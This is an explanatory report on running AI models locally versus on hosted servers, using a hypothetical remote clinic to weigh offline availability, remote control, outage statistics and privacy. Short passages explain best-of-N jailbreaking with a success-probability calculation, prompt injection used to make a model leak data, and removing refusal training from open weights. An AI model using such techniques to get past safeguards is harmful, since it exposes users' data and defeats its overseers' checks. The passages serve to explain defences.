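# Offline availability and remote control in deployed AI systems

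## What changes when an AI model runs on a local device?

An AI model can run on servers that its maker or a cloud company controls, on the user's own phone or computer, or partly on each. The choice affects offline availability, which is the ability to keep working without a network connection, and remote control, which is the ability of someone elsewhere, usually the maker, to monitor, update, restrict or shut down a deployed system. A model on a distant server gives its maker a great deal of remote control but is useless to anyone whose connection fails. A model on a local device keeps working, but its maker has a harder time seeing what it does or stopping it. How much harder varies a lot between products.

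A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its maker or a cloud company, and users reach it over a network. An on-device model has its weights on hardware in the user's possession, such as a phone, a vehicle or a server in a back room. Moving a model from a server to a device mostly means moving these weights, which are a large file of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets the weights, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Inference, which means running the trained model on an input, needs only a copy of the weights, some software and a processor with enough memory. So anyone with a usable copy (an encrypted copy also needs its key) can run the model, whether or not its maker approves.

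Memory limits the size of the model a local device can run. Reddi estimates in *Generative AI at the Edge* that models with fewer than about a billion weights take up 100 megabytes to 2 gigabytes, small enough for phones and tablets. Models with one to ten billion weights take up 2 to 20 gigabytes and need a high-end phone or a single graphics processor. Those with more than 100 billion exceed 200 gigabytes and stay in large data centres. Engineers keep finding ways to fit larger models on devices. Apple's larger on-device model of 2026 has 20 billion weights, more than consumer hardware can comfortably keep in working memory. The device stores them all in flash memory, the slower kind that holds photos and apps, and loads a small part for each prompt, so only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Local models are still usually weaker than those run in data centres.

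Makers accept that for several reasons. Reddi lists faster responses, service that survives a poor connection, and privacy. Cost is another reason. In *Bringing AI to the Edge* (Communications of the ACM), the computer scientist Shishir Patil points out that a cloud provider pays for the electricity each hosted request uses, whereas users pay for the electricity local requests use when they charge their phones.

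### An assistant in a remote clinic

A hypothetical clinic several hours from the nearest hospital has two nurses, a visiting doctor and an AI assistant on the nurses' tablets. The assistant looks up treatment guidance, suggests doses, and issues prescriptions that the clinic's dispensary fills. The clinic connects to the internet through a satellite link that drops in storms, sometimes for a day or more.

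Guidance, suggested doses and prescriptions carry different risks. Guidance changes slowly, so a week-old copy on the tablet is probably fine. A nurse sees a suggested dose before it reaches a patient. A prescription goes straight to the dispensary, and its safety can depend on records stored elsewhere, such as what another clinic gave the patient yesterday. If the assistant stops in a storm, a nurse may have to work out a child's dose from memory. But patients would be better off without the assistant if its maker discovered that it miscalculates one drug for infants and the tablets kept running because no message could reach them.

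Running AI models on local devices is technically plausible. Reddi cites a benchmark in which Nissen and colleagues ran compact models on smartphones for clinical reasoning, including one with 2.7 billion weights, and found reasonable accuracy at acceptable speed. Reddi also warns that an invented diagnosis from such a model can be dangerous.

### One request, hosted and local

Suppose a nurse asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a child who weighs 14 kilograms. If the assistant uses a hosted model, the tablet sends the question over the satellite link with a credential that identifies the clinic's account. The server verifies the credential and checks that the clinic has not used up its allowance. A filter may screen the question. The model then runs on the host's processors and produces an answer, which another filter may screen before the server sends it back. Outside programs use Google's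 hosted models through an interface called the Gemini API. Google's *Safety settings*, part of the API's documentation, states that when a filter blocks text, the request fails with an error code that gives the reason, and the blocked text is not returned.

The host can intervene at every one of those steps. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. If the developer finds the dosing error, it can correct the model on its servers, and every clinic gets the corrected version with its next question. But every step also needs the link, so when a storm cuts it, the nurse gets no answer.

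To run a model on-device, the tablet must first download the weights while it has a connection. The app can then pass the question to software on the tablet, which runs the model on the tablet's own processor and returns the answer. On Android phones, a system component named AICore does this for Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device model. Google states that prompts run locally, which allows offline use, and that AICore has no direct internet access; a separate program handles even model downloads. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, AICore also stores no record of inputs or outputs after processing them.

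When the model runs on the tablet, the nurse can still use it if a storm cuts the connection. But the maker cannot see the nurse's question, and it learns of a wrong answer only if somebody reports it or the tablet later sends back telemetry, which is data about its own operation. If the maker corrects a dose by updating the model, the tablet keeps giving the old dose until it reconnects and downloads the new weights. Until then the tablet is out of contact, meaning that it cannot exchange messages with the controlling server, whatever the cause. The tablet may have no way to detect whether the cause is a storm, a failed server or a deliberately unplugged cable.

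### Five arrangements

Products in use in 2026 fall into roughly five arrangements, which differ in who holds each of these powers.

| Arrangement | Who can see requests | Who can change the model | Who can cut off a user | Who can stop the model | Works without a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The host | The host, for everyone at once | The host | The host, at once | No |
| Hybrid (local model, remote help) | The user; for requests sent to the server, possibly its operator, depending on the design | The vendor: the server part at once, the local part by update | The vendor, from the server part | The vendor: the server part at once, the local part only when the device connects | The local part only |
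| On-device, managed by the vendor | The user; the vendor sees only what the device sends back | The vendor, when the device connects | The vendor or an employer's administrator, if the software allows it and the device connects | The user; the vendor, when the device connects | Yes, once the device has the weights |
| Run by a customer on an air-gapped network | The customer | The customer, usually with files from the vendor | The customer | The customer | Yes, over the customer's internal network |
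| Open-weight | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy, for that copy | Whoever runs the copy | Each holder, for that copy; nobody, for all copies | Yes, on suitable hardware |

The Gemini API is a typical hosted product. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, is the best-known hybrid. Its 2026 generation has two models on the device and three on servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* tells app developers how the two sides differ. The on-device model works offline, has no usage limit and handles about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. The server model handles 32,000 and can reason at greater length, but it needs a connection and has a daily limit for each user, which Apple (2026) ties to the user's iCloud account. Apple advises developers to retry a request on the local model when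 the network fails. In the clinic, that design would continue to provide answers during the storm, but they would come from a weaker model and nobody outside could check them at the time.

Apple also says the servers never store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple. If the design works as Apple describes, a company can run a model on its servers without being able to read the requests, which is why the table's entry on that point is qualified.

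A vendor can keep much of its remote control over a model that runs on a user's device, as long as the device connects occasionally. Google's Chrome browser is an example. According to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, Chrome has downloaded on-device models in the background since 2024, and they can take up as much as 4 gigabytes, so many people probably have a local model they didn't choose. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser replaces the model automatically when a new version is released, and deletes it, even mid-session, if disk space runs low or an employer's policy disables the feature. A vendor can also set a limit in advance with a lease, a permission to run that expires unless a server renews it.

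An air-gapped system runs on a network with no outside connection. Google offers Gemini in this form for governments and regulated industries, on hardware that Google describes as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Billing also takes place on site, so a customer's usage does not appear in Google's cloud console. Phillips (2026), in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, announced that Microsoft's Foundry Local can now run large models on a customer's own disconnected hardware, though only for customers that Microsoft approves. The control plane (the software administrators use to manage the machines) runs on the customer's premises in this version, rather than in Microsoft's cloud as it does in the connected one. The customer's administrators can still watch, restrict and stop the model from another building. Microsoft has promised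 support with updates, but an update can only enter by a route that the customer opens.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker does not have a host's control over those copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges this of the company's own models: if attackers retrain them to cause harm, OpenAI can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Websites that distribute weights can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual misusers, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fix reaches only users who choose to install it. It also lists offline use and keeping sensitive data on the premises as benefits of open weights, both of which are serious advantages for a clinic with an unreliable internet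 connection.

"Open-weight" describes who may hold a model, not where it runs. The largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, and a cloud company that runs one for its customers has a host's full powers over those customers. Models from the same family can also differ in whether their developer can update them remotely. Android Authority reports that Google's open Gemma 4 models are the foundation for Gemini Nano 4, the next version of Google's phone model. Google has a channel for updating Gemini Nano on phones, but not for updating a copy of Gemma on someone else's laptop.

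### Where the safety checks run

Running a model locally doesn't necessarily remove it from supervision, and hosting it remotely doesn't guarantee supervision, because a model and its checks can be in different places. A check here is any step that can allow, block or record a request, such as a content filter, a look-up of the user's account, a pharmacist's approval, or a guard model, which is a small classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs.

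Cocreator, a feature of Microsoft Paint, uses a model on the user's own PC to turn a sketch and a text prompt into a picture. Microsoft sets no limit on how many images a user can make. However, the feature does not work offline. Users have to sign in and stay connected to the internet because the filter against harmful content runs in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft collects the prompts together with device and user identifiers, though it does not store the images, and it may suspend people who repeatedly try to make prohibited pictures. Microsoft therefore has nearly as much control over users who do not tamper with the software as it would if it hosted the model itself.

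Google runs the models behind the Gemini API, but the API's adjustable filters, which cover categories such as harassment and dangerous content, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google considers these models safe enough for most uses without them. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. A company that runs an open-weight model on a rented server can leave out filters altogether.

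Some safety behaviour is part of the model itself and involves no separate check. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the effect of that training is stored in the weights, so a local copy keeps it without a connection. But Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone with the weights can remove it through further training, and Tse and colleagues add that even training on harmless data can weaken it by accident. For example, a clinic that adapted an open-weight model to its local guidelines could unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

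When a check runs somewhere else, the designer has to decide what happens if the device can't reach it. Suppose the clinic's dosing model runs on the tablet, but the check for dangerous drug combinations runs on a regional server that holds the patients' records, and the link drops halfway through a prescription. A fail-open system carries on without the required check and issues the prescription, while a fail-closed system withholds it until the link returns. Paint's Cocreator fails closed, which does little harm. In the clinic, failing open could give a patient two drugs that interact, and failing closed could leave the patient without a medicine for the night.

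Moving the check onto the tablet would let it work without a network connection, but whoever controls the tablet could then switch the check off. One partial remedy from chip makers is the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. It is designed to stop even the device's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside, though the owner can still cut the power.

In remote attestation, a machine's hardware produces a signed proof of which software the machine is running. The maker could require this proof from the tablet before sending it new weights, and the clinic could require one from a server before sending it a patient's records. The proof identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is any good. The tablet also has to send its proof over the link, so during a storm the maker's latest copy may be days old.

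## How often do remote AI services fail, and how much does a local model help?

A hosted assistant can fail because of the clinic's satellite link or the service at the other end. Large AI companies log their own incidents and report each product's availability on public status pages. According to those pages, OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots and programming interfaces were available between 98.8% and 99.99% of the time in 2026. Minor faults are much more common than you would expect from those figures.

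### Incidents and outages

For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (2025), Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected every incident report and outage record that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024. The 542 incident reports covered eight services, including ChatGPT, Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. For ChatGPT, the median time between the starts of consecutive incidents was 2.0 days, and the median recovery took 1.3 hours. For Claude, the figures were 1.7 days and 0.9 hours. More than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours, but at each company about 6 to 8% lasted over a day.

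An incident is any operational problem that the company reports, and many incidents cause no outage. ChatGPT had no outage on 89% of days. During an outage, finding the fault could take longer than repairing it, which made the wait hard to predict. On 10 April 2024, users began reporting trouble at about 17:30. OpenAI announced an investigation at 17:56, identified the fault at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and declared the problem solved at 20:56.

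An availability percentage also depends on how a company counts partial outages, which affect only some users. As Chu and colleagues explain, OpenAI counts each minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes:

counted outage = major outage + 0.3 × partial outage

By this formula, ChatGPT was available 99.66% of the time from February 2023 to August 2024, or about 30 hours of downtime a year. Without the discount, the same records give 99.36%, or 56 hours a year. The discount makes sense for an average over all users, but a clinic among the affected users loses service for the whole minute.

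For 2026, the status pages of OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026) give figures for periods of about 90 days. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports what OpenAI's page showed at a later date.

| Company | Period ending | Chatbot available | Time lost | API available | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 99.91% | 2 hours | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 8 hours | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
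| Anthropic | 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25 hours | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| Anthropic | 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 14 hours | 99.46% | 12 hours |

The August row comes from a later version of the same page by Anthropic (2026). OpenAI warns that its figures are averages across all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a customer who relies on one model may see more or fewer failures.

Trackers that count any open incident as downtime report much lower uptime. Pulsetic's *Service comparison* puts ChatGPT at 73% and Claude at 80% for the 90 days to late November 2026. According to Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), OpenAI had at least one incident open for 448 of the 744 hours in July, yet OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over a period that includes that month. Both figures can be right, because an open incident may affect only one feature or model, and companies keep incidents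 open while they check that a repair has held. In Chu and colleagues' data, checking took up between 44% and 83% of recovery time, depending on the service. The trackers' percentages therefore understate uptime for a clinic that only needs an answer to a dosing question.

It is hard to say whether reliability is getting worse. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Ookla's analysis of 3.7 million problem reports from US users. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of reports. Across four major AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the rise may reflect user growth, since the same fault draws more reports when an app has more users.

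Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a broader registry from status pages, engineering reports and web archives. It contains 709 disruptions between January 2025 and October 2026 that affected developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours, across 17 companies that make models. Anthropic had 303 of them, averaging 2.8 hours, and OpenAI had 175, averaging 5.1 hours. Chu and colleagues similarly found in the older data that the Claude chatbot failed more often than ChatGPT but recovered sooner.

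### The arithmetic for the clinic

Suppose the clinic's tablets work 99.9% of the time, the satellite link 99.5% and the hosted service 99.5%. The figure for the service is close to what Anthropic reported for its API in August. The assistant needs all three at once. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of another neither more nor less likely, the availability of the whole is the product of the three:

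0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.989

A year has 8,760 hours, so the clinic loses the assistant for about 96 of them. The same method gives the results for other designs.

| Design | Available | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| One hosted service | 98.9% | 96 |
| Two hosted services, either of which will do | 99.4% | 53 |
| Hosted service with a full local fallback | 99.9% | 9 |
| The same fallback, but every answer waits for a remote safety check | 98.9% | 96 |

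A second hosted service helps only to a limited extent because both services depend on the same satellite link. With a local model on the tablet, the clinic needs neither the link nor a hosted service, so the only downtime is the 9 hours when the tablet is broken. But if the local model's answers must wait for a check on a distant server that is as reliable as the hosted model's, downtime returns to 96 hours and the local model improves speed at most.

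The clinic can treat functions differently. If the tablet alone provides guidance and suggested doses, they are unavailable for 9 hours a year. Prescriptions that need the regional server to check drug combinations are unavailable for 96 hours a year.

The assumed 99.5% availability for the link is generous. It allows 44 hours of failure a year, and a single bad storm could cause more than half of that. If storms cut the link for a total of five days a year, the hosted assistant would be unavailable for about 172 hours, while a clinic with a full local fallback would still be without an assistant for only 9. A typical service incident lasts an hour or so, and a nurse can often wait or use a saved copy of the guidance, but a storm can leave the clinic without a hosted assistant all day and all night. A local model helps in a place like this mostly because the connection is poor, so an office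 in a city with two good internet lines would gain much less.

### Failures with a shared cause

Real failures are often not independent, and how this affects the calculation depends on the design. When the assistant needs every part to work, overlapping failures cause less downtime than separate ones. If the link and the service always failed at the same time, the clinic would lose about 53 hours a year instead of 96.

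A backup is useful only if it works when the main system doesn't. If two services are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If they always fail together, both will be down for about 44 hours a year, and the clinic will gain no uptime by paying for the second service.

Products from one company are poor backups for one another. Chu and colleagues found that when one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. OpenAI separated its services better, though its API still had an outage on about half of ChatGPT's outage days. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes a more recent incident, which lasted 78 minutes on 28 April 2026 and affected the chatbot, the API, the coding tool and the separate service for governments.

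Services from different companies are probably better backups for one another than services from the same company, but the evidence is limited. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between companies' outages and suggested using one company as a backup for another, but their counts are small. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days (24%), compared with 11% of all days since February 2023. Both companies had more incidents on weekdays, which may explain part of the overlap. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of one another, while Google reported no outage of Gemini. Notebookcheck found that many reports attributed the failures to Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Microsoft's incident history had no matching entry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause.

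Wu found that 95% of the model companies' incident reports omit the root cause. Among disruptions with a stated cause, the most common was failure at an upstream cloud provider (27%), followed by software deployments and configuration changes (20%) and overload (19%). These shares come from a small and possibly unrepresentative set of reports, but *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which used Microsoft's internal records, also identified infrastructure as the main cause. A customer who buys from two AI companies usually cannot find out whether both rent from the same cloud provider.

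Sometimes a failure elsewhere takes down the whole product. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) reports that a fault at an outside supplier disrupted Claude's website for about three hours on 18 November 2025. At other times the model keeps running but loses access to data or services it needs. A large failure of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's cloud service for email and documents, began on 12 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that for more than 24 hours, many of Claude's requests to use customers' mail, calendars or search through Microsoft 365 failed, and that the Claude add-in for Outlook was also affected. A local model would have had the same trouble with those requests because the mail was on Microsoft's servers. The clinic's tablets face a similar problem when the patient records are on a regional server.

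Weather can also disable the tablets and the link together. A regional power cut, such as the one that stalled Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025, could shut down the clinic's satellite equipment immediately and its tablets when their batteries ran out. If the clinic measured the 99.9% figure for its tablets over a few calm weeks without such outages, it would overestimate how well the fallback works in a storm.

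Chu and colleagues found that incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. A clinic open during those hours will lose more of its working day than a 24-hour average implies, while one on the other side of the world may be closed during many of the outages.

### What the fallback costs in quality

Availability measures whether a system answers, regardless of how good the answer is. The difference in quality between the fallback model and the hosted one depends mainly on the hardware.

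Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in two ways. The first compares models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, was about three months. The largest of these models won't fit on a tablet, so this gap applies to a hospital with its own servers, not to the clinic.

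Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The group cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old. A tablet can only hold much smaller models than a gaming card can, and these are probably further behind. The clinic could install a computer with such a card on site and connect the tablets over its own Wi-Fi, but the assistant would then stop if the computer lost power.

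A lag of a year may not matter much for looking up a standard dose, and the clinic can narrow the gap by storing its treatment guidelines on the device. Reddi describes this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a document collection and gives them to the model with the question, so the model needs to have memorised less. In Reddi's view, a moderately sized model with a good index can be about as useful in practice as a much larger one. Stored documents probably help less with a difficult diagnosis, which depends more on reasoning.

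The number of wrong answers the weaker model adds also depends on how often the clinic uses it. Suppose the nurses ask 20 questions a day, and for 3 in every 100 questions the local model gives a wrong answer where the hosted model would have given a correct one. Switching to the local model entirely would add about 219 wrong answers a year. If the clinic used it only when the hosted model was unreachable, which is 87 hours a year in the calculation above, the local model would answer about 73 questions a year and add about 2 wrong answers. Without a fallback, the assistant would leave those 73 questions unanswered. The fallback therefore seems worth having for guidance and suggested doses, which a nurse reads before acting, provided the tablet makes clear which model is answering.

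### When the service closes for good

Annual availability figures don't account for the possibility that a service never comes back. A company can withdraw a hosted model while staying in business, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or close the servers that a whole product depends on.

The AI Pin, a $699 wearable assistant from Humane, went on sale in April 2024. In February 2025, as part of a deal with HP, Humane announced that the pins would lose their connection to its servers on February 28. According to PC Gamer's *The $699 'AI pin' that launched less than a year ago* (2025), owners lost calls, messages and AI answers. The pins kept "offline features like battery level", according to the company's notice, quoted by Willison (2025). Nolan (2025) reported that Humane planned to wipe all remaining customer data on the same day and offered refunds only to customers still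 within the 90-day return period.

Embodied, which made the children's robot companion Moxie, ran out of money in December 2024 when an investor withdrew. Its *Closing FAQs* told parents that Moxie would stop working, probably within days, that the company could not offer refunds, and that the cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". The safety software, KidFilter, which kept conversations to topics suitable for children, also ran in the cloud, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug*.

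Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* introduced a partly local replacement for the company's servers, in the form of software that owners could run on a computer at home. Owners first had to install a final update on the robot, and Embodied said its servers would close no later than 30 January 2025. The company offered no support or further updates. According to the OpenMoxie documentation, the home computer gets the robot's side of the conversation from OpenAI's hosted models, so families still needed an internet connection and an OpenAI account, though they no longer depended on Embodied.

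Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the vendor closes, and that the clinic would need 60 days to find, test and install a replacement. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,440 hours, or about 29 hours a year, comparable to the 44 hours lost to ordinary service outages. In practice, the clinic would lose either nothing or the full 60 days. A local model would prevent that loss only if the clinic already had the weights and all the software needed to run them, and if none of that software had to contact the vendor before starting. Even then, the vendor could no longer correct an error in the doses for infants.

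## Does running a model locally protect the user's data?

Privacy is another common reason for running a model locally. A local model can answer a question without sending it to anyone, so no company has a copy to store, leak or hand to a court. But the device may keep a record, other software may read that record, and the app around the model may send the same data elsewhere. Even so, keeping data local can limit how many people a single breach exposes. Apple argues in *Private Cloud Compute* that data held only on users' devices has no central point of attack. A stolen tablet exposes one clinic's patients, whereas a break-in at a hosting company could expose the patients of every clinic it serves.

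### What a host can keep

Encryption protects a question on its way to a hosted model, but the server usually has to decrypt it before the model can use it. From then on, the user depends on the host's rules about what to store and who may read it. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, and API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic also erases deleted chats within 30 days, but it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years if users let it train models on their chats.

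Anything a host stores can leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

Eligible business customers can arrange zero data retention, under which the host keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. However, OpenAI warns developers that some features may still store data with this setting on. The company also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that they can be manually reviewed and reported, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

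On 13 May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Willison (2025) noted that this included supposedly temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not its Enterprise or Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI said it stored the logs separately, where only a small legal and security team could access them.

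OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement filed with the court on 9 October. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. OpenAI could therefore still be storing a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025, even after the preservation order ended.

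The plaintiffs have since won access to large numbers of chats. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million (Mondaq, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). OpenAI had wanted to provide only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. In March, a judge told it to produce 88 million more logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The two sides were still arguing in August over whether OpenAI had violated the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The 20 million chats were de-identified, but removing names doesn't always make a chat anonymous. A question about a child with a rare disease in a small village could identify the child to anyone who lives there.

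The preservation order could cover only data that OpenAI stored, so it did not affect data from customers with zero data retention. A local model gives the same protection against an order to the host. A court could still order the clinic to hand over the records on its own tablets.

### Why Anthropic kept prompts for 30 days

Logs also help a host catch misuse. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its new Claude Fable 5 model and the more restricted Mythos 5 for 30 days. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that nothing changed for consumers, whose chats the company already kept.

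Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 works is:

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A filter that examines each request separately may detect nothing unusual in the one that succeeds, but the attack is obvious from all 300 requests together.

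By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored data, but a small group of approved reviewers can examine conversations that automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep a copy. Many customers still objected. Anthropic defended the retention rule in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) as a way to research and counter jailbreaks, but conceded that it "carries real costs for us with customers". Banks, law firms and health organisations often have strict rules about who may see their records, and the clinic probably would too.

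Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company offered in September. Customers can keep the monitoring logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August, in which it learns only the type and severity of a problem. Sending warnings to the customer should work well against a thief with stolen credentials, but it seems weaker if the customer is misusing the model.

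In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period, including for the new Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could use zero retention for internal applications until the new system was ready, but Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw that option. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

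### What can leak from a local model

Running a model locally avoids leaving copies of the user's data on a host's servers, but it can lead to new copies on the device. Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024, takes frequent screenshots and lets the user search them with local AI. Security researchers found that the preview version stored text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malware on the PC could copy. Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned the feature. Recall is now off by default, encrypts its database, and requires a face, fingerprint or PIN to open it. These changes make theft much harder, but anyone who turns Recall on still creates a detailed history that would not otherwise exist.

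A lost tablet poses a similar risk. Storage encryption protects the data if the tablet is locked and has a good passcode, and Apple says its version prevents even Apple from guessing an iPhone's passcode. Encryption doesn't protect the data on a shared tablet if the passcode is taped to the back.

Storage encryption also does little against malicious software on an unlocked device. In October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a protected environment for on-device AI on Android. According to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護* (2026), AISeal is meant to keep personal data safe even if an attacker has compromised the phone's main operating system.

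Data can also leave through the software around the model, as it does when Paint's Cocreator sends prompts to Microsoft's filter. A local assistant that searches the web has to send its search terms to a search service. If it also reads web pages or emails, an attacker can hide instructions in them that make the model send out private data, an attack known as prompt injection. Crash reports and other telemetry may contain pieces of a prompt. Some people also accidentally leave a local model server open to the internet.

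An update can also move processing from the device to the cloud. Google advertised Pixel Screenshots, an app that organises and searches a phone's screenshots, as running on the device with "no internet connection needed". Android Authority's *Pixel Screenshots just moved away from using on-device AI only* reports that a later version could also process them in the cloud. The label in the settings changed from "Search your screenshots with on-device AI" to "Search your screenshots with AI". In Android Authority's *Google just made me turn off my favorite Pixel feature*, a user describes learning of the change from the site's news report because Google's release notes omitted it. Users can check whether such an app works with the network turned off, but an app that does could still store data and send it later.

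### Private cloud processing

Pixel Screenshots probably uses Private AI Compute, which Google introduced in November 2025. Apple had announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Both are designed to give a large model on a server some of the privacy of a local one. The operator builds the server so that its own staff cannot read requests, and the user's device confirms that it has reached such a server before sending a request.

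In Apple's original design, a request goes through five steps:

1. The device attaches a single-use credential to the request. Apple issues it with a blind signature, a technique that lets Apple approve a credential without being able to link it to a user later. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
2. A load balancer, which spreads work among servers, offers the device a small group of them. It has no information about who is asking, so it cannot steer a chosen person's request to a compromised server.
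3. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation. The fingerprint of the server's software must match a release in a public log, from which Apple cannot remove an entry without detection.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
5. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. Every restart also changes the keys to its storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

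Google's system also has an outside relay and anonymous credentials, but its 2025 version relied more on Google to check the servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, describes the process. The phone encrypts its request with a public key that comes with its software. Google's key store holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that another Google system, Borg Prime, has approved after checking their attestation. The request then passes through protected servers to Google's AI chips, and a safety filter checks the answer on its way back.

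Google now plans to let its servers keep some data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that works across a user's devices. Google would store this memory encrypted, with the keys held only on the user's devices, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). A protected server would decrypt it briefly to answer a request. A court could presumably order Google to preserve the encrypted data, but Google could not read it if the design works.

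### What the user must still trust

The chips that run the model have to work on readable data. Anderson and colleagues explain that methods for computing on encrypted data can handle some simple tasks, but running a modern AI model this way takes millions to billions of times more computation. Users therefore have to trust the hardware maker, which for Google's AI chips is Google. The auditors concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but Google as an organisation could still expose their data, for instance by having Borg Prime approve an altered server. Users also have to trust the software on their own phones, which handles each request before encrypting it.

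Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips, in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the system in 2026 to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel processors. Involving more companies doesn't necessarily make the system easier to compromise, because Apple requires hardware from at least two independent vendors to verify the software on components that could leak user data. A flaw in one vendor's hardware may therefore not be enough for an attack to succeed. Apple phased in the protections over a summer preview, so the earliest users had fewer of them.

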